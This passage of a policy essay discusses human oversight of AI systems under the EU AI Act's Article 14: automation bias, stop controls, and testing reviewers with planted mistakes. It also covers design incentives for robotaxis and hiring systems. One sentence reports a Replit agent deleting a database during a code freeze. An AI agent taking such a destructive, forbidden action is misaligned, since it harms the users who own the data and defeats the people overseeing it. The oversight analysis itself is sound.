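Teaching the recruiter about automation bias wouldn't give them more time. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier make the related criticism that the Act concentrates on the provider's duty to make people aware of the bias and doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause it.

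A forum essay, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that accurate systems are harder to supervise because people trust them and stop noticing failures. Bainbridge made much the same point about industrial plants. Article 14 explicitly mentions automation bias, so the essay goes too far in claiming that the article doesn't acknowledge such problems. But the essay is right that the article offers no solution beyond making people aware of the bias.

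### A stop button, and proof that people use it well

The duty to provide a stop control can still be worthwhile, because it doesn't depend on anyone watching closely. Suppose the hiring system starts wrongly rejecting 20 people a day, and the employer learns of it from a complaint. With a stop control, the recruiter can stop the wrongful rejections that day. If the employer has to get the vendor to turn the system off and that takes two weeks, another 280 people are wrongly rejected.

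Requiring the system to halt in a safe state is also useful because the designer has to work out in advance what happens to half-finished work. That planning also helps when the system fails while running unsupervised. Declaring a stop is not enough, as a Replit customer discovered when an agent deleted a database during a code freeze. Stop controls also don't help until somebody notices the problem.

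Rules can also require evidence that oversight works. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, back any planned human oversight with empirical evidence, and then get public approval. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that an override button exists, but needs an experiment to find out whether people press it at the right times.

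Planting mistakes is one way to run that experiment, though it can take a lot of reviewers' time. Suppose a regulator wants good evidence that reviewers catch at least 90% of serious mistakes. Reviewers who catch exactly 90% would find 29 planted mistakes in a row only about 5% of the time, so finding all 29 would be fairly convincing. If only one decision in 1,000 normally contains a serious mistake, a realistic test needs 29,000 decisions. At two minutes each, that is almost 1,000 hours of work. Planting mistakes more often shortens the test, but it also makes reviewers more alert, so they may do better in the test than in their jobs.

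A weaker, shorter test can still expose reviewers who approve nearly everything, since even reviewers who catch half of all mistakes have about a 3% chance of finding five in a row.

### How the rules affect the design

American standards currently give a company planning a large robotaxi fleet a reason to keep a driver's controls in its cars. The standards don't require anyone to use the controls, so the company pays for equipment that may not provide any oversight. If NHTSA's proposals become final, cars without controls will be easier to build in large numbers. Dual-mode cars will still have to meet all the requirements for a driver, so companies will have a reason to choose clearly between the two designs.

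Article 14 makes it hard to sell a high-risk system with no human role, but it lets the provider decide how large that role is. The cheapest response is to build the system to run alone and add an approval screen. A provider who takes the duty seriously may have to slow the system down, produce explanations that people can check, or delay decisions so that someone can reverse them. If the final oversight standard accepts later review where live intervention is infeasible, a system built to run alone could comply without a live supervisor, provided people can still stop it and undo its decisions.

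Remote staff oversee Zoox's vehicles, and the company told NHTSA that these staff would monitor the demonstration rides to keep passengers and vehicles safe. NHTSA reviews the crash reports and decides whether the service can expand. In the EU, from December 2027, someone on the employer's staff will be responsible for overseeing a hiring system, and the employer will largely decide how much time that person gets for the work.
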